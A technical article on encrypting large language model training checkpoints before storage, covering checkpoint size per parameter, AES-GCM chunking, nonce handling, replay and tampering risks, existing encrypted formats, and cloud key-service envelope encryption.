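# Encrypting model checkpoints before they reach storage: methods, speed and who holds the keys

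## What a checkpoint contains and where it can be encrypted

Training a large language model takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), and failures are common in clusters of that size. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had a failure every 2.8 hours during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. Training runs therefore save their full state at intervals, as checkpoints, and restart from the latest one after a failure. Checkpoints of large models take up several terabytes. They usually go to storage shared by many people and programs, either a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers, or a cloud object store such as Amazon S3.

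Anyone who can read a checkpoint in storage can copy the model. If the training machines encrypt the checkpoint before sending it to storage, a thief needs a key as well as the files. This takes processor time at every save and restart, and adds the work of managing the keys.

### Fourteen bytes per parameter

The model's weights, also called its parameters, make up the smaller part of a checkpoint. Most of the bytes belong to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each training step. The usual choice is Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter: one of its recent gradients (the first moment) and one of their squares (the second moment). Most large runs also train in mixed precision. They do the bulk of the arithmetic with 16-bit weights, which are small and fast, and apply the updates to a 32-bit master copy, because many updates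 are too small for a 16-bit number to register. Each parameter then takes

2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 + 4 (two 32-bit moments) = 14 bytes.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count the same 14 bytes in *TierCheck*, and *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The moments must be saved for a run to resume cleanly. Without them, according to *LLMTailor*, training can restart with large spikes or noisy updates. The rest of the checkpoint, which consists of random seeds, configuration and the position in the training data, is tiny by comparison. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, Maurya and colleagues list 13 GB of 16-bit weights, 82 GB of 32-bit optimizer data and about 40 MB of metadata.

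Fourteen bytes per parameter is a fair but slightly low estimate for pretraining checkpoints. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 501.3 billion parameters whose pretraining checkpoint took 7.7 TB, or 15.4 bytes per parameter. During reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, the checkpoint grew to 14.5 TB, nearly 29 bytes per parameter. The report's account of checkpointing does not break down either figure, so the reason for the increase is unclear. Benchmark figures also vary. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, gives 15 TB for the trillion-parameter model in its storage test, 13.2 TB of it optimizer state, while *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) lists the same test at 18 TB.

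A checkpoint can leave out the 16-bit weight, since a program can recompute it from the 32-bit master copy. That leaves 12 bytes per parameter, and low-precision optimizers can shrink this considerably. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to 5 bytes by replacing the master weight with a 16-bit weight and an 8-bit correction, and by storing each moment in 8 bits. *M+Adam* (2026) compares some intermediate recipes by how much memory the weights and optimizer state permanently occupy, which is also the amount a checkpoint would have to save.

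| What the run saves for each parameter | Bytes | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight, 32-bit copy, two 32-bit moments | 14 | 14 TB |
| The same without the 16-bit weight | 12 | 12 TB |
| 32-bit weight, two 16-bit moments (*M+Adam*) | 8 | 8 TB |
| 16-bit weight, two 16-bit moments (*M+Adam*) | 6 | 6 TB |
| 16-bit weight, 8-bit correction, two 8-bit moments (Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues) | 5 | 5 TB |

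Encryption work grows with the number of bytes, so the last recipe would cut it by almost two thirds. Not all large runs have adopted such recipes. Reflection AI, for example, still kept its master weights and optimizer state in 32 bits.

### The path from accelerator to storage

A trillion-parameter training state does not fit on one accelerator, so training frameworks split it across several. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices among accelerators, and pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators a run of consecutive layers. Each accelerator has its own process, which writes its part of the state, called a shard, when a checkpoint is saved. Even the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint above, saved from eight GPUs, consists of 156 files.

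To train faster, the framework also runs several copies of the whole model side by side on different batches of data. These data-parallel copies combine their gradients at every step and so hold identical weights, which means that only one copy has to reach storage, as Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, points out. (Some frameworks also divide the optimizer state among the copies. Every copy's processes then have something to write.)

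Collecting the whole state on one machine before saving would be simpler, but IBM Research's *IBM and PyTorch change one line of code to massively improve AI* warns that this can crash a run. IBM instead had each GPU write to its own directory, and changed PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, so that this also works on object stores. Because no single machine holds the full checkpoint, hundreds of processes must encrypt their shards separately, and all of them need keys.

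Within one process a save goes as follows:

1. The process copies its tensors (arrays of numbers) from accelerator memory to host memory, the server's ordinary RAM.
2. It serializes them, which means arranging them and their metadata as a stream of bytes.
3. It writes the bytes to a file system or sends them to an object store, in either case usually over a network.

*Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes how PyTorch's standard save function works through these steps in order while training waits. This is synchronous saving, and the wait is called the stall. Asynchronous saving lets training continue sooner. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides asynchronous saving into a snapshot phase, which interrupts training to copy the state to host memory, and a persist phase, in which a background thread writes that copy to storage. In *Anatomy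 of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the stall for an 18 GiB checkpoint at 8.4 seconds with asynchronous saving and 28.6 seconds without it.

Even the snapshot can overlap with training. Weights and optimizer state change only when the optimizer applies its update, so Maurya and colleagues copy them while the model processes a batch and computes gradients. Reflection AI does much the same. Its trainer delays the update until the copy has finished, and a separate service on each node then writes the data out, even if the training job has crashed in the meantime.

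Host memory is the natural place to encrypt a checkpoint because the data already passes through it, and a background writer can encrypt it there without holding up the accelerators. Andersen and colleagues let each background write finish before starting the next save, because unfinished copies can otherwise pile up until host memory runs out. Encryption can therefore lengthen the write without slowing training, as long as encrypting and writing together fit between two saves.

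A checkpoint may also pass through other memory or drives before it reaches shared storage. Han and colleagues keep recent checkpoint data in the memory of a neighbouring machine, and Lockwood infers from traffic at the storage end that many trainers write first to drives inside the training nodes and copy to shared storage later. A scheme that encrypts only during that copy leaves plaintext on those drives.

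### What a thief needs

Continuing the training run requires all 14 bytes per parameter, but using the model requires only two. The optimizer's moments aren't used to answer prompts, and a thief who wants to train the model further on new data can start a fresh optimizer. The thief also needs to know the architecture, much of which can be worked out from the tensor names and shapes recorded in the files.

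The weights needed to run a model are a small part of its checkpoint. For Beam, whose weights Reflection has published, the 16-bit weights take 934 GiB (about 1 TB), or 13% of the pretraining checkpoint. An 8-bit version takes 469 GiB, and Reflection made it without further training or sample data. A version with most weights in 4 bits takes about 274 GiB and required roughly six hours of calibration on one machine with eight GPUs. At the same ratios, a trillion-parameter model would take 2 TB in 16 bits and a little under 0.6 TB with most weights in 4 bits. An intruder with some computing power inside the victim's network could therefore shrink the model before copying it out. Encrypting only the 16-bit weights would not help, because the intruder could recover them by rounding the 32-bit copy.

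Stored checkpoints are a better target for thieves than the training machines' memory. A single node holds only a small part of the model while the job runs, whereas storage keeps all the shards together until someone deletes them. Storage also often holds many checkpoints. Reflection saved one every 250 steps in pretraining and every 2 steps in reinforcement learning, so a slightly old checkpoint is nearly as good as the latest. Backups and replicas give thieves more places to steal from.

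An intruder who can write to storage could alter a checkpoint so that it runs programs on the training cluster at the next restart. PyTorch's default file format is Python's pickle, and Andersen and colleagues note that loading a pickle file can execute code hidden inside it. Secrecy alone does not prevent this, so checkpoint encryption should also detect changes.

### Keys, and five places to encrypt

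Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext that looks like random bytes, and to turn it back. The key that encrypts the checkpoint itself is the data key. A wrapping key encrypts only data keys, so an organisation can store each encrypted data key beside the checkpoint and guard the wrapping key somewhere else, typically in a key service. Encryption also takes a nonce, a value that may be public but must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat can expose the data. Avoiding repeats takes some care when a thousand processes are writing at once.

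Encryption can happen at any of five points between the process and the disk.

| Where encryption happens | Who can still read the plaintext | Who gets only ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Writing process, before it passes data on | The process itself; administrators of the training node, who can read its memory; anyone who can obtain the data key | The file system, the network, the storage service and its staff, anyone holding a drive |
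| Client file system, the part of the operating system on the training node that talks to storage | All of the above, plus other programs on a node that has loaded the key, if file permissions admit them | The network, the storage service and its staff, anyone holding a drive |
| Network link | The training node; the storage servers and their administrators; anyone holding a drive | Someone tapping the network |
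| Storage server | The training node; the storage service and any staff who can use its keys; anyone whose read requests the service accepts; someone tapping the network, unless the link has its own encryption | Someone with a drive or a raw copy of its contents |
| Drive | The training node; the storage servers and their administrators; anyone whose read requests they accept; someone tapping an unencrypted link | Someone who removes a drive or buys a discarded one |

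The top two rows are client-side encryption, and the storage-server row is server-side encryption. Combining the lower rows still gives less protection than client-side encryption. Even if files are encrypted on the link and again on the drive, the plaintext passes through the storage server's memory in between, and the server decrypts the files for every reader it accepts. An intruder with a stolen storage password therefore gets the model, whereas client-side encryption would leave them with ciphertext. Customer-supplied keys give intermediate protection. The customer sends a key with each request, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get the model, but the storage service has both the key and the plaintext while it handles the request.

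Even when the writing process encrypts the checkpoint, the storage system still has each file's size and arrival time, which is enough to estimate the model's size. Lockwood did this for 40 production runs, assuming 14 bytes per parameter, and puts his error at about 15%. None of the five protects the plaintext in the training node's memory.

### A running example

The later calculations use one hypothetical training run. Its model has one trillion parameters, so at 14 bytes per parameter each checkpoint is 14 TB. The run uses 16,384 accelerators in 2,048 nodes of eight. These hold 16 data-parallel copies of the model, each on 1,024 accelerators in 128 nodes, and only one copy writes the checkpoint. Each of that copy's 1,024 processes saves 13.7 GB, or 109 GB per node. Storage accepts 1 TB/s, so a save takes at least 14 seconds, with each writing node sending 7.8 GB/s.

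The number of writers matches the MLCommons test, which also saves its trillion-parameter model from 1,024 processes. The storage speed is close to the best on record. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* lists 877.5 GiB/s (942 GB/s) as the top checkpoint-writing result of the 2026 round, and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports nearly 1 TB/s on part of a supercomputer's storage. Production runs write far more slowly. Lockwood found background writes of 50 to 200 GB/s in data on 85,000 checkpoints from customers of VAST Data, the storage vendor he works for. At those speeds, writing 14 TB would take 70 to 280 seconds.

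Both choices make encryption more demanding. Slower storage would give the processors more time to encrypt each byte, and if all 2,048 nodes shared the writing, each would encrypt only 6.8 GB instead of 109 GB.

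## Encrypting checkpoint files in authenticated chunks

In the running example, each of 1,024 processes holds a 13.7 GB shard in host memory and has to encrypt it before sending it to storage. The usual choice is AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption that makes the data unreadable and adds a short tag that exposes any later change. It is fast, and all the major cryptographic libraries include it. But a large training run can reach AES-GCM's limits on message length and message count, and one mistake with nonces removes most of its protection.

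### AES-GCM step by step

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, scrambles one block of 16 bytes at a time under a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Longer data needs a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher to many blocks. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is one such rule, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard for it. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specifies four inputs: a key K, a nonce (normally 96 bits), the plaintext, and optional associated data, which GCM protects against changes but leaves readable. Encryption then runs as follows, where ⊕ (XOR) gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ:

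1. Encrypt a block of zeros with AES. The result, H, is a second secret, needed only for the tag.
2. Append a 32-bit counter to the nonce, which gives a 16-byte block. The tag uses counter value 1, and the data starts at 2.
3. Encrypt each counter block with AES and XOR the result with the next 16 bytes of plaintext: C₁ = P₁ ⊕ AES(K, nonce‖2), C₂ = P₂ ⊕ AES(K, nonce‖3), and so on.
4. Line up the associated data, the ciphertext and a block recording their lengths as blocks X₁ to Xₘ, and compute S = X₁·H^m ⊕ X₂·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H. The multiplication is that of a finite field with 2^128 elements.
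5. Mask the sum to get the 128-bit tag: T = S ⊕ AES(K, nonce‖1).

XORing twice with the same string restores the original, so decryption repeats step 3. Decryption also recomputes the tag from the ciphertext and compares it with the stored tag. If they differ, it returns an error instead of plaintext.

Steps 1 to 3 would be enough for secrecy, but without a tag, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an intruder could reverse the sign of any weight in a stored checkpoint without knowing the key.

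### How much data and how many messages

The 32-bit counter limits a message to 2^32 − 2 blocks, which is 64 GiB (68.7 GB) less 32 bytes. A 13.7 GB shard fits within this limit, but the 109 GB that a whole node writes would exceed it if the node saved it as one message.

A second limit restricts how many messages one key can encrypt. Dworkin requires the chance of ever repeating a nonce to be at most 2^−32. With random 96-bit nonces, the chance of a repeat among q messages is about q²/2^97. The standard caps these nonces at 2^32 messages per key, where the chance is about 2^−33. Nonces built from a counter avoid this cap. The suggested layout is a 32-bit device identifier followed by a 64-bit count of that device's messages.

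Long messages also make forgery easier. An attacker can craft an altered ciphertext that passes the check with probability of about n/2^t, where n is the number of blocks and t the length of the tag in bits. For a whole shard and a 128-bit tag that is about 2^−98, which is negligible. With a 32-bit tag it would be one in five. (The standard allows such short tags only for much smaller messages.)

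The 2007 text still applies, although NIST announced in March 2024 that it would revise it. According to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), participants at two workshops had called the limit of 2^32 messages a significant problem. The call proposed either a cipher with 256-bit blocks, which leaves room for longer nonces, or a standard way to derive a fresh key and nonce for each message. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), whose comment period closed on July 31, still did not include a draft of the revised text. It proposes a wider variant called wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and perhaps 2^64 messages per key, and confirms that NIST will remove support for tags shorter than 96 bits. None of this affects a checkpoint writer that uses 128-bit tags and changes keys often.

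### What a repeated nonce reveals

Suppose a process encrypts two pieces of data, P and P′, under the same key and nonce. Step 3 masks both with the same AES output, which cancels when someone XORs the two ciphertexts:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

Anyone who can read the storage can do this without the key. If they also know P, they can recover all of P′. This could easily happen when fine-tuning a published model, because the first checkpoint holds public weights. If a later checkpoint reused the same nonces, an attacker could use those weights to recover the new ones.

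Reusing a nonce also breaks authentication. Two tags made with the same key and nonce, T and T′, contain the same mask, AES(K, nonce‖1), so T ⊕ T′ cancels the mask and leaves an equation in which the hash key H is the only unknown. An attacker who solves it can compute valid tags for their own ciphertext. Dworkin therefore considers unique nonces almost as important as a secret key.

Training jobs are more likely than most programs to reuse a nonce, because they restart from saved state. A message counter kept in memory resets to zero after a crash. A checkpoint also includes the run's random seeds, so that a restarted job makes the same random choices. If random nonces came from that generator, they would repeat too, quite possibly over slightly different data, so they should come from the operating system's generator. Generating a new data key for every shard at every save is simpler still.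 The chunk number can then serve as the nonce, because no key encrypts two chunks with the same number.

### Splitting a shard into chunks

A whole shard fits in one GCM message, but this makes restarts awkward. A single tag covers the entire message, so the restarting process can't verify any data until it has processed the whole shard. It has to either hold 13.7 GB of unverified data or read the shard twice. One damaged byte on a disk would also make the whole shard fail authentication, without showing where the damage is.

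Programs that encrypt large files split them into chunks and give each chunk its own nonce and authentication tag. A process loading a checkpoint can then verify and load one chunk while the next is still arriving, and can refetch a damaged chunk without refetching the rest. It can also read only part of a shard, which helps when a run restarts on a different number of accelerators and each process needs pieces of several old shards.

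The tags take up almost no space. In the running example a shard divides into 203 full chunks of 64 MiB and a partial one. That makes 204 tags of 16 bytes, 3,264 bytes in all. Smaller chunks still add little, but they use up the message limit quickly if all 1,024 processes share one key and pick random nonces:

| Chunk size | Chunks per shard | Tags per shard | Saves before a shared key reaches 2^32 messages |
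|---|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB | 204 | 3,264 bytes | 20,560 |
| 2 MiB | 6,520 | 104 kB | 643 |
| 64 KiB | 208,617 | 3.3 MB | 20 |

The smallest size is roughly that of Crypt4GH, a format for genetic data. According to its *Encryption Algorithm*, Crypt4GH encrypts segments of at most 64 kB using ChaCha20-Poly1305, an alternative to AES-GCM, with a new random nonce for each segment. A run that saved every two steps, as Reflection AI did in reinforcement learning, would reach the safe limit for a key shared across saves after 40 steps with chunks of the smallest size, and after about 1,300 steps with 2 MiB chunks. Using a new key for each save avoids this problem.

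### Keeping chunks and shards in their places

A separate tag for each chunk proves that the chunk is genuine, but not that it is in the right place. If the file stores each chunk's nonce beside it, an intruder with write access can swap two chunks along with their nonces and tags, and both will still pass verification. If shards share a key, chunks can also be moved between shards. Because many shards contain tensors of identical shape, the checkpoint would load without an error but with weights in the wrong places.

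Associated data lets the reader detect a chunk that is in the wrong place. When encrypting a chunk, the writer includes its run, step, shard and chunk number as associated data. The reader builds the same data from the chunk it expects and never copies it from the file. If chunk 7 sits where chunk 6 should be, the reader computes the tag with chunk number 6 and the check fails.

| Included in the associated data | Change that the tag then exposes |
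|---|---|
| Run identifier | Data from another run |
| Step number | A shard from an older save among newer ones |
| Shard number and number of shards | Swapped shards, or a set made for a different division of the model |
| Chunk number | Reordered or duplicated chunks |
| Number of chunks in the shard | A shortened file, if the reader also counts the chunks |

This doesn't make the file larger, because both sides can work out the description themselves. The fields need fixed lengths. If the writer just joined the digits together, step 12 and shard 3 would produce the same text as step 1 and shard 23.

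### Replaying an old checkpoint

Associated data does not stop someone from bringing back a complete old checkpoint. Suppose the latest save is from step 50,000, and an intruder deletes every save after step 40,000 or edits the small file that names the latest save so that it points to step 40,000. When the job restarts, it loads the checkpoint from step 40,000. The data is genuine and has the run, step and shard numbers the job expects, so every tag passes. The run loses 10,000 steps of work, and any fault the developers trained out of the model during those steps returns.

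Dworkin notes that GCM does not prevent such replays and suggests putting a sequence number or a timestamp in the associated data. This helps only if the program loading the checkpoint knows which value to expect. The number of the latest complete save must therefore be stored somewhere the intruder cannot write to, such as the job scheduler's database, and not in the same bucket or directory as the checkpoints.

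Engineers sometimes go back to an older checkpoint on purpose, for instance after a run has become unstable, so the job can't reject everything but the latest save. It should instead require an explicit instruction to load an older one. The resumed run also needs a new identifier. Otherwise, when it reaches step 50,000 again, the abandoned save from that step would pass as the current one.

### CryptoTensors and two simpler formats

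Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, build encryption into Safetensors, a widely used file format for model weights from the company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file has a readable header, which lists the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor, followed by the raw numbers. A program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would rule that out, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts the tensors one by one:

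1. The library draws a random data key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with it.
2. It encrypts each data key under a single wrapping key, which the paper calls the master key.
3. It adds the wrapped keys, nonces and tags to the header, together with a pointer to where an authorised reader can get the wrapping key and rules for who may load the file.
4. It signs the header with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect a change to it.

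When loading a file, the library checks the signature and the rules, fetches the wrapping key, and decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it. The encrypted numbers take up the same space as the originals, so an ordinary Safetensors program can still open the file, but the weights will be noise.

Encryption increases the file size only by about 0.25 KB of header per tensor. Zhu and colleagues measured a total increase of 178 KB for a 32-billion-parameter model with 707 tensors. Each tensor's share includes 124 characters of text for the wrapped key, two nonces and two tags, and the rest is names and punctuation. When they profiled one large tensor, copying memory took far more of the extra time than encryption did.

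In the paper's design, one nonce and one tag cover a whole tensor of any size. The later version 0.2.3 of the CryptoTensors library instead splits tensors into 2 MiB chunks by default and keeps all their tags in the header, which adds about 139 kB for a shard of the running example. It draws a random starting nonce for each tensor and adds the chunk number to the last 32 bits. If the sum overflows, CryptoTensors stops with an error. Stopping is safer than repeating a nonce, but because the starting value is random, the error will sometimes occur by chance. With 6.7 million chunks in a 14 TB checkpoint, roughly one save in 640 would trigger the error and require encrypting a tensor again.

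The library leaves the associated data empty. A moved chunk still fails verification, because each tensor has its own key, each position has its own nonce, and the signature covers the header and all the tags. However, nothing ties the whole file to a training run or step. This matters less for distributing finished models, which is what the format is meant for. A training team would have to write the run, step and shard into the header before signing and check them after loading. A thief could also read the names and shapes of the tensors in the header.

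The cloud company CoreWeave uses a simpler design in tensorizer, its library for loading models quickly from a network. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, the library encrypts chunks of up to 2 MiB with XSalsa20-Poly1305, another authenticated cipher, and can process them in parallel. It does not encrypt or authenticate names, shapes and other metadata, and the documentation warns that it does not protect against reordered or missing chunks. An intruder who can write to storage could therefore rearrange a model without the key. The user has to store the key, which is either random or derived from a passphrase.

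MindSpore, a training framework from Huawei, can encrypt the checkpoints it saves during training. *Model Encryption Protection*, part of the documentation for release 2.0, shows how to pass a key and the mode "AES-GCM" to the save function and the same key to the load function. MindSpore can also load encrypted checkpoints split across several files. In the examples, the key is written into the training script, where anyone who can read the code could find it. Users have to arrange the key's storage and distribution themselves. According to the documentation, they should also overwrite the key in memory afterwards, using a few lines of low-level code.

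### Compress and compare before encrypting

Good ciphertext looks random, so a compression program can't shrink it. Encrypting the same data with a new key or nonce also produces entirely different ciphertext. This prevents deduplication, in which a storage system keeps only one copy of repeated data. *XET* (Denis, 2026) specifies a deduplication protocol that splits large files into chunks based on their content and detects repeated chunks across files. It would find no repeats among separately encrypted checkpoints. To save space, compression and deduplication have to happen on the training machines, before encryption.

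Encryption can prevent deduplication from saving storage, but the amount lost depends on the training run. In full pretraining, almost every 32-bit value changes between saves, so few chunks repeat exactly. Fine-tuning often leaves most of the weights fixed, in which case each save repeats most of the previous one.

Incremental saving, which writes only what has changed, has the same requirement. *Towards Efficient End-to-End Encryption for Container Checkpointing Systems* (Stoyanov, Reber and colleagues, 2024) builds encryption into CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a running program by copying its memory to disk. Administrators usually encrypt CRIU's output with a separate program, so they would have to decrypt it to find out what has changed since the last save. The paper's version, CRIUsec, identifies the 4 KB pieces of memory that the program has modified since the last save, then encrypts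 each one independently.

CRIUsec encrypts these pieces with AES-XTS, which Lustre's client-side encryption also uses. AES-XTS produces no authentication tags, so CRIUsec detects changes by computing a keyed checksum over each piece's ciphertext, memory address and process number, and it stores one combined value for the checkpoint. The address serves the same purpose as the chunk number in GCM's associated data. On memory-heavy programs, CRIUsec was on average 1.57 times as fast as existing encryption tools. On a web server under heavy load, whose checkpoints contain many small files, it was up to 100 times as fast as the slowest of them. Stoyanov and colleagues caution that the method depends on CRIU's own data format and that PyTorch checkpoints may need a different one.

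A training framework could follow the same order by comparing tensors with the previous save, compressing what has changed, and then encrypting it. Restoring step 50,000 might then require some chunks saved at step 40,000, whose associated data contains the older step number. The checkpoint needs an authenticated list of which step each chunk comes from, or it loses its protection against mixing old and new data.

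### Checkpoints that can run programs

Tampering with a pickle checkpoint can do more than damage the model, because loading the file can run an intruder's code. AWS's managed tiered checkpointing service loads pickle data from Amazon S3. Because of this risk, AWS treats the S3 bucket as part of the training cluster's trust boundary in *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* and advises customers to restrict and monitor access to it.

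Server-side encryption does not protect against an intruder who uploads a malicious checkpoint, because the storage service would encrypt the file like any other and decrypt it on request. With authenticated encryption on the training machines, an intruder without the key can't produce a valid tag, so the load stops. This works only if the loader verifies each chunk before passing any of it to pickle and refuses unencrypted files, since the intruder could otherwise upload an ordinary pickle file. Safetensors avoids the danger for tensors by storing only data, but a checkpoint also contains other Python objects, which many programs still save with pickle.

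AES-GCM uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who can decrypt a checkpoint can also forge one. A digital signature can prevent this because readers need only the public key to check it, but the signature must cover a cryptographic hash of the ciphertext. The signature in CryptoTensors covers only the GCM tags. Someone with the data key knows the hash key H, so they can change the weights and then adjust one 16-byte block to keep the old tag valid. (Amazon's client-side library for S3 addresses a related weakness of GCM with a check called key commitment.) For most training runs, protection against tampering therefore depends, like secrecy, on how few people and programs can obtain the data keys.

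## Data keys, wrapping keys and the cloud key service

A run may need a checkpoint months after the processes that encrypted it have exited, so the training job has to store the data keys too. In envelope encryption, it stores them beside the checkpoint in encrypted, or wrapped, form, while the wrapping key stays inside a key service. On Amazon's cloud, this service is AWS Key Management Service (AWS KMS), whose wrapping keys are called KMS keys.

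### One envelope, call by call

AWS's *GenerateDataKey* sets out the procedure. For one shard of the running example it goes as follows:

1. The training process sends AWS KMS a GenerateDataKey request, which names the wrapping key and the length of the data key, here 256 bits.
2. AWS KMS generates a random data key and returns it twice, once in plain form and once wrapped.
3. The process encrypts its shard with the plain key, chunk by chunk.
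4. It erases the plain key from memory.
5. It stores the wrapped key with the shard, for example in the file's header.
6. At a restart, the process that loads the shard sends the wrapped key back in a Decrypt request.
7. AWS KMS checks the caller's permission, unwraps the key and returns it in plain form.
8. The process decrypts the shard and erases the plain key again.

The shard itself never passes through AWS KMS. The wrapped key in AWS's sample response is 167 bytes long, so 1,024 of them add 171 kB to a 14 TB checkpoint. AWS says that KMS keeps no copy of anything it encrypts, so losing a wrapped key means losing its shard. The wrapped keys therefore need the same backups as the data.

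On Google Cloud, the client generates the data key locally, encrypts the data with it and then has Cloud KMS wrap the key, as Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes. The stored result is equivalent, but the key is only as random as the generator on the training node, which matters in a program that restores its random seeds from a checkpoint. Google Cloud also mentions deriving the key from a password, but a training job has no reason to do that when the operating system can supply 32 random bytes. Azure Key Vault likewise wraps a key that the client supplies.

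### Encryption context and the log

A GenerateDataKey request can include an encryption context, a set of labels such as run=r17, step=50000 and shard=12. According to AWS's *Encryption context*, AWS KMS uses the labels as associated data when it wraps the key. The Decrypt request must supply exactly the same labels, including capitalization, or it fails. If an intruder swaps the wrapped keys of two shards, or puts an old wrapped key beside a new shard, the request fails before any data reaches the training job. As with a chunk's associated data, the loading program should build the labels itself.

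Azure Key Vault also accepts associated data when the wrapping key is an AES key used with GCM. According to an article from RSA Conference, AWS goes further by letting administrators write access rules based on the labels.

According to AWS, its audit log, CloudTrail, records every cryptographic operation by default. AWS's example log entry for *GenerateDataKey* includes the caller, the time to the second, the network address, the wrapping key, the length of the data key and the encryption context, but not the data key itself. The context is logged in readable form, so it should not include anything confidential, such as the codename of an unannounced model.

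If the encryption context includes the run, step and shard, a security team can see from the log that an unfamiliar machine has unwrapped the keys to, say, step 50,000. Checkpoint decryption happens outside AWS KMS, so the log does not show whether the caller copied the key or how often they used it. An intruder who takes a plaintext data key from a node's memory leaves no entry in the log.

### One key per shard, per node or per checkpoint

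If each of the 1,024 writing processes requests its own data key, a save takes 1,024 calls. Alternatively, one process on each of the 128 writing nodes could request a key and share it with the other seven. A single process could also request one key for the whole checkpoint and derive the others from it:

shard key = KDF(checkpoint key, save identifier ‖ shard number)

Here KDF is a key derivation function, such as HKDF, which turns a secret and a label into a new key. The function is one-way, so someone with a shard key can't compute the checkpoint key or the key to another shard. The process that made the request can send every other process its own shard key over an encrypted connection. It can also send the wrapped checkpoint key to the other 127 nodes for each to unwrap, but that brings the total back to 128 calls.

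| Layout | Calls per save | Share of a 10,000-per-second quota | What one leaked key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data key per shard | 1,024 | 10% | 13.7 GB |
| One data key per node | 128 | 1.3% | 109 GB |
| One data key per checkpoint, with derived shard keys | 1, or 128 if every node unwraps it | 0.01%, or 1.3% | 14 TB for the checkpoint key, 13.7 GB for a shard key |

The quota in the table is the lowest default for symmetric keys in AWS's *Request quotas*. Six regions allow 20,000 requests per second, and Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland allow 100,000. Each account has a separate quota in each region. Requests for data keys and requests to unwrap them count toward the same quota, including those that other AWS services make for the customer. Guides written before July 2024 give lower figures because AWS doubled the quotas that month (AWS, 2024).

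Even if all 1,024 calls arrive in the same second, then, they use a tenth of the smallest quota. Space is tighter in a custom key store, where the customer keeps the wrapping keys in separate hardware. AWS allows 1,800 requests per second for each such store and will not raise the limit for one built on its CloudHSM hardware. Two runs of this size that saved in the same second would exceed it. (A restart can need far more calls than a save, since all the copies of the model have to load.)

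A program can also reach the quota by calling the key service for every chunk. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* describes a mode of its Tink encryption library that creates and wraps a new data key for each encryption. In this mode, with 64 MiB chunks, the running example would make 208,896 calls per save, or about 15,000 per second over 14 seconds. Tink can instead wrap a set of keys once and use it for many encryptions.

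Since the quotas allow all three layouts, the choice depends mainly on what a leak would expose. Unencrypted data keys can end up in a crash dump or a debugging log. With one key per shard, a leaked key exposes the state of just under a billion of the model's trillion parameters, which is of little use alone. Separate keys give much less protection against an intruder who steals the job's credentials, because the intruder can then unwrap all of them with 1,024 Decrypt requests, although those requests are logged.

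Using one key per node has little benefit. It saves 896 calls, but the quota already allows them, and it makes nonces harder to manage. If eight processes share a key and each numbers its chunks from zero, every nonce occurs eight times. To avoid this, the processes would have to include a process number in the nonce or derive eight separate keys. One key per shard is the simplest choice for a run like the example, and a derived layout makes sense for a custom key store or for tens of thousands of writers.

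### Reusing data keys

Key caching keeps an unencrypted data key in memory and reuses it, up to a limit on the key's age or on the amount of data it encrypts. AWS suggests caching to customers who exceed their request quota, and the AWS Encryption SDK, a library for client-side encryption, supports it. Caching also lets a job keep saving checkpoints if the key service is briefly unreachable.

If a shard key is reused for 100 saves and then leaks, it exposes that shard in all 100 checkpoints. The log shows one key request instead of 100, and the encryption context can no longer be tied to a single step. Chunk numbers alone also stop working as nonces, because they restart from zero at every save and would repeat under the same key.

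Deriving a fresh key for each save from a cached one avoids reusing a nonce with the same key only if the label used in the derivation never repeats. If the label contains only the run and the step, a job that returns to an older checkpoint and unwraps the old key will eventually reach the same step again, derive the same key and use it with the same nonces to encrypt different weights. Adding a random save identifier to the label prevents this.

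AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* recommends using a data key once or only a few times. A training run can easily follow this advice by having each process request a new key for every save and use it only once. Each process can request the key a few minutes early, while training continues, so that a slow call to the key service doesn't delay the save.

### Rotation and leaked data keys

Rotating a KMS key gives it new secret material under the same identifier. If the customer turns on automatic rotation, AWS KMS rotates the key once a year by default. Customers can choose a different interval or rotate the key on demand, but AWS allows only 25 on-demand rotations per key. AWS KMS wraps new data keys with the latest material and keeps the older material for unwrapping, so existing checkpoints still load without code changes.

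AWS finds no additional security benefit in rotating wrapping keys, because the old versions remain usable, and recommends it only to customers whose contracts or regulators require it. That judgement depends on wrapping keys never leaking from AWS KMS. If one version did leak, rotation would at least protect the checkpoints saved after it.

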